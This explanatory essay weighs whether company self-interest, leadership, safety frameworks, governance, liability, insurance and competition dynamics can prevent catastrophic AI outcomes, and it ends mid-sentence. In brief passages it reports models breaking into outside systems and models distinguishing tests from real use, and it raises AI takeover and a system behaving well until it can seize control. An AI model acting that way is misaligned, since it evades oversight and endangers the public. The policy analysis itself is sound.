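# Why safety-minded AI companies and shareholder pressure may not prevent catastrophic outcomes

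## The claim that companies will restrain themselves

A handful of companies build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. The heads of several of them have said that such systems could one day kill a great many people or escape human control, but that their companies will prevent this. Many outsiders are inclined to agree, reasoning that no company wants to destroy its customers, its owners or itself, so none will release a product that could. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two researchers who think that superhuman AI would kill everyone, expect this objection from their readers. *Making Sense of the Death Race*, a page of the online companion to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, includes it in the form "If everyone dies, they die too."

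### Terms

A *catastrophic outcome* is harm so large that no company could pay for it, such as mass death, a lasting loss of human control over AI, or human extinction. In 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, told prospective investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and that all the world's insurers together might be unable to cover an AI catastrophe, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. (An IPO, or initial public offering, is a company's first sale of shares to the public.)

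A *frontier AI company* is one that trains the most capable general-purpose models of its time. It is *safety-minded* if its leaders say that such catastrophes are possible and that avoiding them is part of the company's purpose.

*Deployment* means putting a model to use, whether by customers or by the company's own staff. The everyday argument concerns only products on sale. Mint's *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* notes that Anthropic uses its models in its own research and development. A model that the company keeps off the market may therefore already be helping to build the next one. Anthropic concedes that flaws could pass from one model to its successor this way, and that its staff might struggle to find them.

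An *externality* is a harm from a decision that falls on people other than the one who decides. Frontier AI companies impose externalities even on each other. Anthropic warns its investors that a serious accident involving anyone's frontier model could damage the whole industry's reputation. The public would suffer far more from such an accident, but has no vote in any of these companies.

*Limited liability* means that shareholders can lose only what they invested. Someone who pays $100 for a share can lose at most $100 on it, however much harm the company does to the rest of the world. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (the S-1 is the document a company files with the US securities regulator before it lists), Zvi Mowshowitz compares Anthropic's shares with its bonds and concludes from this that the two would perform identically if AI killed everyone.

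### The companies and their owners

Anthropic's most direct competitor is OpenAI, and *Anthropic's IPO* (2026) also names SpaceX, Google and Meta as rivals. As of December 2026 these are the owners:

- Anthropic belongs to its founders and employees, to Amazon and Google, and since November to public investors. The seven co-founders kept roughly 3.2% of the ordinary shares each, according to an article on insiders' holdings in Financial Express. They also control one special share that carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, as a companion piece, Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, explains.
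- OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, belongs to a nonprofit foundation, Microsoft, employees and other investors. When the company reorganized in October 2025 the foundation held 26%, by ForkLog's account. Microsoft held roughly 27% and employees and investors the remaining 47%, according to OpenAI's *our structure*. The company has raised large sums since then, so the split has probably changed.
- Google, with its laboratory Google DeepMind, belongs to Alphabet, a listed company.
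- Meta is a listed company too, and its founder Mark Zuckerberg has long held most of the votes through a special class of shares.
- xAI merged with SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, which sold shares to the public in June 2026.

Owners, suppliers and rivals overlap. Google competes with Anthropic, rents it computing power and has committed up to $40 billion to it.

By late 2026 these companies need money on a scale that few businesses ever have. Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026) reports that OpenAI postponed its stock market listing and raised $11 billion in November at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, after first hoping for at least $30 billion at about $1.4 trillion. CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026), citing unnamed people familiar with the company's finances, reports that OpenAI may burn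 $45 billion in cash in 2026. Anthropic has promised its suppliers more than $600 billion over a decade and must pay much of that even if it doesn't use the computers. Over the summer, both companies had disclosed that their models had broken into outside systems, and both had paused some training. In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warned that within six to twelve months AI could be capable of leading a swarm of agents that takes over the entire internet.

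### The strongest version

Self-preservation alone makes a thin argument. A careful defender of the companies would rest the case on five supports.

The first reason to expect restraint is self-interest, which is stronger than the slogan suggests because an accident can hurt a company without killing its customers. Anthropic tells investors that failing to manage safety risks could harm its brand, business and finances, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. Its decision-makers also have their own money at stake. Amodei kept about 237 million shares after the listing, worth some $23 billion at the first day's closing price of $97.17. A scandal well short of catastrophe could cost him a good part of that, so he has reason to attend to small failures before large ones occur.

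The leaders of these companies may also be sincere about the danger. Sam Altman wrote in 2015, shortly before he co-founded OpenAI, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that such talk also won attention and tens of millions of dollars from worried funders, and it may have. But if fear were just good marketing, one would expect the biggest technology companies to have joined in, and mostly they did the opposite. Zuckerberg, for example, judged fears of an AI takeover more hysterical than valid in 2016. Amodei, at least, has repeated his worry when doing so could hurt him. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic CEO Vows to Prioritize AI Safety Over Commercial Pressure* reports that on the day of the listing he pledged that Anthropic would take as long as necessary to be confident its systems were safe, and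 would yield to neither business nor political pressure. Such a pledge is easy to make, but a sincere leader with a majority of the votes behind him is in a better position than most executives to keep it.

Leaders have also put promises in writing. A company's *safety framework* is a public document that lists the safeguards required for each dangerous capability and the conditions under which the company would stop. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counts 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025. Outsiders can hold a company to a written rule, but not to its chief executive's good character. Most of these measures remain voluntary, though, and rules that depend on test results need reliable tests. According to the report, models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so a dangerous capability may go unnoticed until after the model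 is released.

The fourth support is corporate structure. Anthropic and OpenAI are both *public benefit corporations*, for-profit companies whose directors must by law balance profit with a stated public purpose. At Anthropic, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are supposed to be independent of the company, can elect and remove a majority of the directors. At OpenAI, the foundation appoints the board, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) still describes the nonprofit as in control. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* reports that, under an agreement with California's Attorney General, the head of OpenAI's safety committee sits on the foundation's board but not on the commercial company's. These arrangements are meant to ensure that somebody with the power to dismiss directors has a reason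 to care about more than the share price.

The last reason given for expecting companies to restrain themselves is pressure from investors. Investors have put in enormous sums and want them back, and US securities law requires a company that sells them shares to disclose what might go wrong. Risks take up 93 of the 335 pages in Anthropic's filing, compared with 38 of more than 250 in SpaceX's earlier one. An investor who reads those pages can demand precautions or decline to buy. A pension fund that owns shares in nearly every company on the market has a further motive to press for caution, because a disaster that wrecked the economy would hurt all its holdings at once.

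The five restraints together make a stronger case than any one of them, but how much stronger depends on whether they fail independently. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each would fail to stop a reckless deployment half the time. If the failures were independent, all five would fail together about one time in thirty-two. But independence is doubtful, because a cash shortage, or a rival a few weeks behind, would affect the founders' fortunes, the leaders' judgment, the wording of the written rules, the directors and the investors all at once. Restraints that fail for the same reason add little protection to each other, so the chance of all five failing could be much closer to one in two than to one in thirty-two.

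### Nothing, something, enough

People who argue about these restraints often talk past each other, because they are defending or attacking three separate claims:

1. The restraints do nothing.
2. The restraints lower the risk of a catastrophic outcome.
3. The restraints lower that risk enough.

It is hard to believe that AI companies care only about sales. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Amodei argues that AI will go very differently if its makers are obsessed with safety than if they pay it little attention, and few of his critics need to dispute that.

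People who argue against relying on the companies need to reject only the third claim. They can think that Anthropic's trust is well designed, that OpenAI's foundation means what it says and that both companies' written rules make them safer, and still conclude that the remaining danger is far too high. Evidence that a company did something careful or reckless therefore does not settle the matter.

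Amodei has put the chance that something goes "quite catastrophically wrong" on the scale of human civilization at between 10 and 25 percent. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with the standard of bridge engineers, who aim for less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of serious structural failure over fifty years. The low end of Amodei's range is ten thousand times that limit. Even if restraints cut a 10 percent risk a hundredfold, the remaining risk would be 1 in 1,000, which is still a hundred times what engineers accept for a bridge, and it would fall on everyone.

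The comparison with bridges is not entirely fair, because engineers have built thousands of them and can count the failures, whereas Amodei is guessing. AI may also bring benefits that no bridge can. Amodei thinks it could compress a century of scientific and medical progress into a decade, and a person with an incurable disease might reasonably accept some risk for that. People can disagree about how much risk is acceptable, but it is much harder to justify a risk anywhere near 10 percent, especially when the people who choose it impose it on billions who have not agreed to it.

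A company can keep its own risk low while the risk from the whole industry remains much higher. Anthropic acknowledges in its filing that the rest of the industry may not adopt similar safety measures, and that its own approach may not fully make up for this. If five careful companies each had only a 2 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, and those chances were independent, the chance that at least one of them would cause a catastrophe would be nearly 10 percent.

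### Who holds which view

Most leaders of safety-minded companies accept that the danger is real and expect to combine speed with safety. Amodei speaks of a "race to the top", in which a careful company at the front pulls its competitors toward higher standards. Anthropic's founders go further in their letter to prospective shareholders, presenting the stock market listing itself as a step toward reducing the risks. Musk's explanation for joining the race is bleaker and includes no reason to think it will end well. He said in 2025 that he had dragged his feet on AI for years, then decided that it was coming with or without him and that he would rather be a participant than a spectator.

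Yudkowsky and Soares reject the whole approach because they think anyone who builds a superintelligence kills everyone, so a restraint helps only if it stops the project. They also answer the objection that the builders would die too. They allow that greed plays some part, since an engineer who believes that a rival would destroy the world anyway may see no reason to turn down the salary. But they give more weight to ordinary optimism, to habituation among people who regularly swap doom estimates at work, and to the gap between saying something and feeling it. They point out that enthusiasts have often harmed themselves. Max Valier, an Austrian rocket pioneer, died in 1930 when one of his experimental engines exploded, and the chemist Thomas Midgley got lead poisoning from the lead that he insisted was safe.

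Such anecdotes show that self-interest can fail even in clever people who have every reason to be careful. That is enough for the argument, although anecdotes can't establish how often it fails. Valier's apprentice went on to develop better safety precautions. Engineers usually learn from accidents in this way, but only if someone survives to do so.

Mowshowitz falls somewhere between these camps. He admires Anthropic as a business and expects it to do well, but he reads the filing as a sign that the company will not slow down unless the whole industry does. He also thinks the filing plays down the danger "quite a lot".

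Finally, some people think that ordinary incentives mostly work. They seldom argue the point at length because they see little to argue about. Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, said in 2018 that the idea of an all-conquering AI overlord was overhyped; Amazon is now one of Anthropic's largest shareholders. If Bezos is right, the worst a frontier AI company can cause is expensive harm of a familiar kind, and lawsuits, lost customers and a falling share price will restrain it much as they restrain a carmaker. People who hold this view therefore disagree with Amodei mainly about how large the harm could be. These incentives work through losses that the company itself has to bear, so they weaken as the harm grows beyond anything the company could lose.

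## How much of a catastrophe's cost the company bears

A company can decide whether to pay for a precaution by comparing its price with the expected loss it avoids, which is the size of the possible loss multiplied by its probability. A 1 percent chance of losing $100 million is an expected loss of $1 million, so a precaution that removes this chance is worth buying for $600,000 but not for $2 million. A company that would have to pay for all of the harm can make this decision correctly even if it cares only about its own money. But a company can't lose more than it is worth, and a catastrophe would cost far more than that.

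### The judgment-proof problem

Lawyers call people or firms *judgment-proof* if they cannot pay the full amount a court orders. In *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), the legal economist Steven Shavell studied how being judgment-proof affects their behavior before an accident happens.

In a simple version of his model, a company spends an amount x on care. The more it spends, the lower the probability p(x) of an accident that does harm h. The total cost to everyone, the company included, is

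x + p(x) × h

and this is lowest where one more dollar of care reduces the expected harm by exactly one dollar. Now suppose the company's assets, y, are smaller than h. It can pay only y after an accident, so its own expected cost is

x + p(x) × y

and it stops spending where one more dollar of care saves it one dollar of its own. Because y is smaller than h, it stops too early. Such a company takes too little care even if the law makes it liable for every dollar of harm, and the shortfall grows as the harm outgrows the assets.

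An AI catastrophe could cost the world far more than even a very large AI company has to lose. Anthropic was worth about $1.5 trillion at its offer price, counting shares that employees and others may still receive, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Suppose a model made by a company of that size might cause an accident costing the world $20 trillion, and the company could make the accident one percentage point less likely by spending $50 billion. The precaution would save the world 1 percent of $20 trillion, or $200 billion, which is four times its price. But the company has only $1.5 trillion to lose, so the precaution would save it 1 percent of that, or $15 billion. If the company counts only its own losses, it will decline to spend $50 billion to save $15 billion.

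The figures for other sizes of accident, with the same one-point reduction in probability, are:

| Cost of the accident | Saving to the world | Saving to the company |
|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| $1.5 trillion | $15 billion | $15 billion |
| $20 trillion | $200 billion | $15 billion |
| $200 trillion | $2 trillion | $15 billion |

The company's interest matches everyone else's for damage up to $1.5 trillion, which gives a good deal of protection against ordinary accidents. Beyond that point its incentive to be careful stops growing, so it would pay no more to avoid human extinction than to avoid its own bankruptcy.

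The same arithmetic applies to the decision to deploy a model. If a release would earn the company $40 billion and add one percentage point to the probability of the $20 trillion accident, the company has an expected net gain of $25 billion, while the rest of the world bears nearly all of a $200 billion expected loss.

A richer company has more to lose, so growth gives it more reason to take precautions. A company worth $5 trillion would just break even on the $50 billion precaution. But a large company can put a dangerous activity into a subsidiary with few assets of its own, and then it has less at stake than its size suggests.

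The victims would collect much less than $1.5 trillion, because most of a company's market value reflects expected future profits, which the accident would wipe out. The Tech Portal reports that Anthropic held $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September 2026. It received about $79.4 billion more from the public offering, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*, and $26 billion from a private sale of shares to other technology companies. These sums total roughly $237 billion, just over 1 percent of the harm in the example. Anthropic has promised its suppliers far more than that, and they might claim part of the money too.

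### What customers will pay for

The profit motive works much better for harms that fall on customers. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models this with one provider that licenses a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that want a customer service chatbot. The chatbot lowers an agency's costs, but if it insults someone or gives bad legal advice about a cancelled booking, the agency suffers the fine or the damage to its reputation.

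The game has four steps. The provider decides how much to spend on making its model safer. Each agency then bargains with the provider over the fee for using it. After that, each agency decides how much to spend on further safety training of its own, and finally the agencies compete for customers. Tsoy assumes that an agency's cost per unit of output is

a + b / n^β

where n is the effective amount of data used for safety training, a is the cost that would remain with a perfectly trained model, b reflects how expensive the avoidable mistakes are, and β sets how fast more data reduces them. Each additional batch of data therefore helps less than the one before.

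Tsoy assumes in the main model that the provider is not liable for accidents and suffers no damage to its reputation. The provider still has a reason to invest in safety training, because an agency that expects fewer expensive mistakes will pay a higher fee. But it may invest too little, because it pays for the training while bargaining leaves part of the benefit with the agencies.

Competition among the agencies has a more encouraging effect, because an agency whose chatbot makes fewer mistakes has lower costs and can take business from its rivals. Part of its gain is their loss, so the agencies generally spend more on safety than would maximize their combined profits. This result is about competition among customers and doesn't carry over to competition among the developers of frontier models. Safety spending can also exceed the level that maximizes combined profits and still be too low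 for the public.

Tsoy's analysis is theoretical, but the mechanism is plausible for the mistakes it covers, which Tsoy describes as lower-impact errors, "not catastrophic risks". The analysis is hard to extend to such risks because a travel agency pays for safety to avoid its own losses, and it would bear hardly any of the harm if the model helped somebody build a biological weapon.

Even if everyone in the world were a customer, it would be hard to fund the $50 billion precaution through the market. A $20 trillion accident spread evenly over eight billion people costs each person $2,500, so reducing its probability by one percentage point is worth $25 to each. The precaution would cost only $6.25 per person, so everyone would gain if everyone paid. But each person gets the protection whether or not they pay, so each does best by letting others pay.

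Trout (2025) argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that market forces add to the pressure of liability when a product hurts the people who buy it, but put too little pressure on companies to prevent catastrophic accidents that hurt outsiders. Trout works for an AI insurance company and so has an interest in finding a gap that insurers could fill, but his reasoning on this point agrees with Tsoy's.

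Anthropic has told investors that safety work is "resource-intensive", that its returns are unclear and that it competes for funds with computing power and staff, according to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*. It also disclosed that about 6 percent of the computing power for its AI research went to safety work in a sample week in July. That figure alone doesn't show that Anthropic spends too little, because some safety research needs people far more than computers. But unclear returns are to be expected from work that mainly benefits people who don't pay for it.

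### Executives would die too

A catastrophe could kill a company's executives, and limited liability does not protect them from that. They therefore have more motive to prevent one than the worked example allows for, but only in some cases. A cyberattack or an engineered disease could cost the world $20 trillion and leave most executives alive. Where an accident would kill everyone, a purely selfish executive would still count only his own death out of eight billion. He might accept a 1 percent chance of dying in return for enormous wealth and a place in history, much as some people accept serious risks to climb a mountain, but he would also be risking everyone else's life.

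Most leaders of safety-minded companies are probably not that selfish. But a leader who cares about everybody still has to act on his estimate of the danger, and fear of death doesn't make that estimate accurate. Amodei can put the danger from AI as a whole at 10 to 25 percent and still believe that his company's next model adds almost nothing to it, or even reduces it, particularly if rivals would go ahead without him. An executive who thinks a release has a one in a million chance of killing him has about as much reason to fear it as a drive of a few hundred miles.

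Several developers make such estimates, which creates a further problem that the philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). They consider a group of well-meaning people, any of whom can take a step that affects everyone. Each person makes their own imperfect estimate of whether the step would do more good than harm, and takes it if they think it would. The step then happens if even one of them approves, so the outcome depends on whoever is most optimistic.

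Suppose that releasing a certain kind of model would do more harm than good, and that a conscientious developer, acting without greed or haste, has a 16 percent chance of mistakenly concluding the opposite. If five such developers judge independently, the chance that at least one makes this mistake and releases the model is about 58 percent. With ten developers, it is over 80 percent.

Real developers don't judge independently, because they read the same research and hire from each other, so five of them provide fewer than five separate chances of error. Shared errors lower the 58 percent figure, but they also make it less likely that anyone notices the mistake. The curse is also weaker when others can undo a bad decision. A company can withdraw a chatbot in an afternoon, but it can't recall a model that thousands of people have already downloaded.

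The developers making these estimates are also an unusual sample, because people who thought such systems were far too dangerous to build mostly did not found companies to build them. Trout lists overconfidence among the reasons to expect too little care from a young industry with many venture-funded startups.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg recommend that people in this position share their evidence or defer to what the group would decide. Someone who alone favors going ahead should take the others' reluctance as evidence that he has made a mistake. This is good advice, and a sincere leader could follow it immediately. However, he would have to give more weight to his competitors' judgment than to his own, which company founders tend to be reluctant to do.

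### Making the company liable

One remedy for companies not paying for the harm they impose on others is *strict liability*, under which a company pays for the harm it causes whether or not it was careless. This would help victims of accidents that a company can afford, because they would not have to prove what a careful AI developer would have done differently. They would still have to prove that the company caused the harm, and do so soon enough to matter, because delay can make even affordable harm profitable, as DuPont's decision to keep polluting illustrates. Strict liability changes nothing in the worked example of the $20 trillion accident, because the company's $15 billion saving is already based on it losing everything it has.

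Under *negligence*, the more common rule, a company pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. This can give a judgment-proof company a stronger reason to be careful than strict liability does. Suppose the accident has a 4 percent probability without the $50 billion precaution and 3 percent with it. Under strict liability, the precaution lowers the company's expected payment from $60 billion to $45 billion, a saving too small to justify its cost. Under negligence, it lowers the expected payment to zero, because a careful company owes nothing, and the $60 billion saving justifies spending $50 billion.

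In *Judgment Proofness Under Four Different Precaution Technologies*, Dari Mattiacci and de Geest (2003) compare several legal solutions, including punitive damages. They recommend a negligence rule both when a company can reduce only the probability of an accident and when it can reduce the size of the harm. They would base damages on the average harm in the first case and the actual harm in the second.

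The advantage may not hold for frontier AI. It requires a court to know which precautions were reasonable, and experts do not yet agree on what would make a very capable model safe. It also requires that a company keep its value if the court finds it was careful. If a catastrophe would ruin the business whatever a court decided, the precaution again saves it only $15 billion. When a careful company does avoid paying, its victims receive no compensation.

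In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), law professor Gabriel Weil proposes strict liability together with punitive damages for near misses. If an AI system caused a modest harm in a way that could easily have been a catastrophe, the company would pay for that harm and for the risk it took with everyone else. It would have to pay before a catastrophe, after which there may be no company left to pay or no court to order payment.

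In the worked example, the company would leave $18.5 trillion of a $20 trillion accident unpaid. If near misses with the same cause are twenty times as likely as the accident, punitive damages of $925 billion for each near miss would make up for the unpaid amount, since twenty times $925 billion is $18.5 trillion. The $50 billion precaution makes the accident one percentage point less likely and a near miss twenty points less likely, so it would save the company $185 billion in expected punitive damages. Added to the $15 billion the precaution saves the company without punitive damages, this equals the $200 billion that the precaution is worth to the world.

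In principle, Weil's proposal can repair the incentive completely, but only if the company can pay the damages. If near misses were only five times as likely as the catastrophe, the company would have to pay $3.7 trillion for each one, which it does not have. With these numbers, the proposal gives the full incentive only if there are at least twelve or thirteen near misses for each catastrophe. It can't work at all for a danger that gives no warning, such as a system that behaves well until it is able to take control.

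American courts would also need new law. The Supreme Court held in 2003 that punitive damages more than nine times the compensation will rarely be constitutional, and $925 billion for a near miss that did $100 million of harm would be 9,250 times the compensation. Someone would also have to estimate how close the near miss came to being a catastrophe. In a trial over the summer's break-ins by AI agents, one honest expert could easily tell the jury that the chance of something far worse had been one in a hundred, and another that it had been one in a million.

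### Insurance

A legislature could instead require developers to carry insurance for the harm they might do. An insurer that could pay for a $20 trillion accident would charge about $200 billion less if the company took the precaution, which would give the company a strong financial reason to take it.

In *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, Shavell (2005) finds that compulsory insurance tends to make companies more careful when insurers can observe how careful they are, and less careful when insurers cannot. A company that pays the same premium whatever it does has even less reason to be careful than an uninsured one. Requiring insurance can also keep companies with few assets out of an activity, including some whose work would be worth the risk.

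LawAI, an institute that studies law and AI, uses fire insurance to explain another advantage of having one insurer cover a whole industry. A homeowner who makes his house fire-resistant also protects his neighbors, but he ignores that benefit when deciding what to spend. A company that insures the whole street counts that benefit, because it would pay for damage to any of the houses. Similarly, an insurer of every frontier AI company would gain from safety research that any one developer might leave to the others.

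Trout therefore proposes a narrow mandate that would require a few major developers to buy insurance against the catastrophic risks that ordinary policies exclude, preferably from one specialized insurer that they own together. A developer could not meet the requirement through an insurer it alone owns, because it would then just be moving its own money around.

Anthropic warns in its prospectus that all the world's insurers together might lack the expertise, as well as the money, to cover a catastrophe. It describes the market for AI-specific insurance as "nascent and evolving" and says it may be unable to get some cover on reasonable terms "or at all", according to National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*. It might then face "potentially significant uninsured losses". In the prospectus's summary of risks, Anthropic adds that its "contractual protections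 and insurance may be insufficient", according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*.

Companies have legal reasons to list every danger they can think of in a prospectus, so this passage doesn't show how likely a catastrophe is. Its claims about insurance, however, match what insurers are doing. By mid-2026 they had filed 2,369 exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies across 49 US states, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic's IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*. EconoFact, a site where economists explain policy, notes that insurers lack reliable data on AI incidents for predicting large losses.

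OpenAI had secured only about $300 million of insurance cover for emerging AI risks by October 2025, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds*, citing the Financial Times. Semafor's *Insurers grapple with covering AI claims* (2025) notes that the figure is disputed, but a $20 trillion accident would cost tens of thousands of times that amount. OpenAI was considering setting aside investors' money to pay claims itself, and Anthropic was already using its own funds toward a $1.5 billion settlement. Setting money aside helps a company pay ordinary claims on time, but it doesn't raise the limit on what the company can lose.

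Insurers may become better at this with practice. The cyber insurance market took roughly 20 years to mature, according to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, and even then insurers had no good way to verify their customers' security. They could price the risk but do little to reduce it. If AI insurance develops at the same pace, it will mature in the 2040s.

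### The nuclear precedent

Nuclear power in the United States is an earlier case of an industry whose worst accident insurers would not fully cover. In the 1950s private insurers offered about $60 million of cover per reactor, and electricity companies were unwilling to build reactors without more. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, the government promised another $500 million per accident and limited the industry's total liability to the combined amount, about $560 million.

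Congress later replaced most of the government's promise with a pool. Each operator now buys about $500 million of private insurance for each site. If an accident costs more than that, the owners of every commercial reactor in the country must contribute, up to roughly $160 million per reactor. Together, the insurance and the contributions come to a little over $16 billion. After a serious accident, the operators also give up most of their legal defenses, so victims don't have to prove that anyone was careless.

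Under the Act, victims of a moderately large accident can expect payment without years of argument about fault, and each operator has a financial reason to worry about safety at everyone else's reactors. But Congress also limited operators' liability because it wanted reactors built. An operator that has paid its share of the $16 billion does not have to use its remaining assets to pay for the rest of the harm. Congress has promised to consider further compensation if an accident exceeds the limit, so in practice victims or taxpayers would bear the excess.

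A pool for AI without such a low limit could do more. Suppose five companies, each worth $1.5 trillion, had to pay for one another's accidents with everything they owned. Together they would have $7.5 trillion at stake, so the $50 billion precaution would save them $75 billion, and they would have good reason to insist that any member that needed it buy it. They would still refuse to spend $100 billion on a precaution worth $200 billion to the world. The most careful of the five would also probably not stake its existence on the conduct of the least careful unless a law compelled it to.

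Unlike all of these remedies, a court order to stop does not depend on what a company can pay. On November 12, 2026, four nonprofits, including the consumer group Public Citizen, asked a California court to forbid five leading developers from developing or deploying new models. Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* reports that the nonprofits rely on a state law against unfair competition and say they have had to divert resources from other work to deal with harms that AI is already causing. They cite the companies' own warnings as evidence of the larger danger. In CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech*, the head of one of the four groups complains that executives have issued such warnings for years but "keep racing."

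## How competition changes a careful company's choice

A company whose leaders fear a catastrophe may still race toward one if they expect their rivals to go ahead anyway. *Racing* means choosing more speed and less safety than the company would without rivals. Even leaders who are neither greedy nor careless may race, because slowing down gives up some of the company's lead and removes only its own part of the danger, while its rivals keep adding theirs.

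### Skimping on safety to finish first

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) turns this reasoning into an early mathematical model that later researchers still build on. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a randomly assigned capability c and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, finishes first. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

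No team in the model wants a disaster. Each values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is *enmity*. A team doesn't care who succeeds if e = 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if e = 1. Each team's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and μ, so μ sets how much skill matters. When μ is small, the teams are nearly equal in skill, and skimping on safety can easily decide the race.

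Suppose no team knows how capable it or anyone else is. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε wins more often, by ε/μ, and each extra win is worth s × e to it. But it would have won anyway in 1/n of cases, where n is the number of teams, and in those cases it has made a disaster more likely by ε. The gain and the loss balance at

s = μ / (e × n)

or at complete safety if this comes to more than 1. With two teams and both μ and e equal to 1, each team chooses s = 0.5 and the chance of a disaster is 50 percent. With five teams, it is 80 percent. If enmity falls to 0.5, two teams take full precautions, but five teams still have a 60 percent chance of disaster.

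Knowing more about each other makes the teams less safe. In the example with two teams and maximum enmity, the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 67 percent if each learns the other's capability, because a leader who sees a rival close behind cuts safety to stay ahead. More teams usually make a disaster more likely too, except when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. In that case only weak teams skimp on safety, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others.

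The model partly supports trusting sincere leaders. A team that cared about humanity and not about who won would have an enmity near zero and take full precautions. But every team in the model has the same enmity, and a sincere leader may reasonably fear a rival's victory because he thinks the rival is careless.

### A prize not worth winning

Armstrong and his co-authors assume that a team that succeeds is glad it raced. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) shows that companies may race even when they would be better off if nobody did. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means a system that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of mental tasks. Each company divides its resources between speed, which improves its chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which makes a catastrophe less likely but delays arrival.

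If more companies share a fixed pool of resources, the industry shifts more of that pool to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous. The three economists also find a critical market size, below which a company can expect to gain from achieving AGI and above which companies race even though achieving it has a negative expected value. Giving each company more resources always speeds up AGI, but whether it raises or lowers the danger depends on whether the market is above or below that size. In the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hurt a company whether or not it joined such a race, so it may as well join and hope to win.

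Suppose, for illustration, that AGI is worth $100 billion to the company that builds it first if no catastrophe follows, that a catastrophe would cost every company $200 billion, and that whoever builds AGI has a 40 percent chance of causing one. A company without rivals would expect 0.6 × $100 billion − 0.4 × $200 billion, a loss of $20 billion, so it would not build. Now suppose a rival will certainly build. If the company stays out, it expects to lose 0.4 × $200 billion, or $80 billion. If it enters with an even chance of winning, it also expects to gain $30 billion, which reduces its expected loss to $50 billion. It therefore enters, although both companies would prefer that neither built AGI.

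This reasoning holds only if the rival will go ahead regardless. If the rival would hold back, the company does best to hold back too, since it would lose $20 billion by building and nothing by holding back. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each side does better by defecting whatever the other side does. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* (2026) disputes the familiar argument that "they" will build the technology if "we" don't, and in this example the company's best choice depends on whether that argument is true.

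For entry to make sense, the company must also add little to the danger by entering. If its entry raised the chance of a catastrophe from 40 percent to more than 52 percent, the company would do better to stay out. In a crowded field, a newcomer probably adds less than that, so each company can say with some justification that its withdrawal would hardly matter.

Executives who warn about AI and build it anyway are therefore not necessarily hypocrites. In the example, a law that stopped both companies would save each of them $50 billion. Bueno de Mesquita similarly argues that companies may call for regulation not only out of public spirit but also because common rules would relieve the pressure to cut safety.

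### When a shared disaster drops out of the decision

It seems natural to expect that a large enough disaster would frighten everyone into stopping. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that it would not. Two players compete to deploy AGI, which is worth V. The one who deploys first, the leader, pays an investment cost I. The other, the follower, gets a share S of the value. With probability q the system is safe, and otherwise there is a disaster that costs each player D. Their expected payoffs are:

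- leader: (1 − S) × q × V − (1 − q) × D − I
- follower: S × q × V − (1 − q) × D

The expected loss from the disaster, (1 − q) × D, appears in both lines, so it cancels out when a player subtracts one line from the other to decide whether to lead or follow. Leading is better whenever V is greater than I / ((1 − 2S) × q), a threshold that does not depend on D.

Suppose the winner takes everything, the system has an 80 percent chance of being safe and deployment costs $100 billion. Each player then wants to deploy first once AGI is worth more than $125 billion, whether a disaster would cost each of them $20 trillion or $200 trillion. But deployment is worth the risk to the leader only if AGI is worth at least $5.1 trillion with the smaller disaster, or about $50 trillion with the larger one. Tan calls the range between the two thresholds the "suicide region", because players there deploy even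 though they expect to lose by it. A worse disaster makes this region larger because it raises the second threshold without changing the first.

Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence, where a state that holds back can expect to survive. The state compares peace with a war in which it would lose D, so it does become more cautious as war becomes more destructive.

The algebra is correct, but the conclusion depends on four assumptions:

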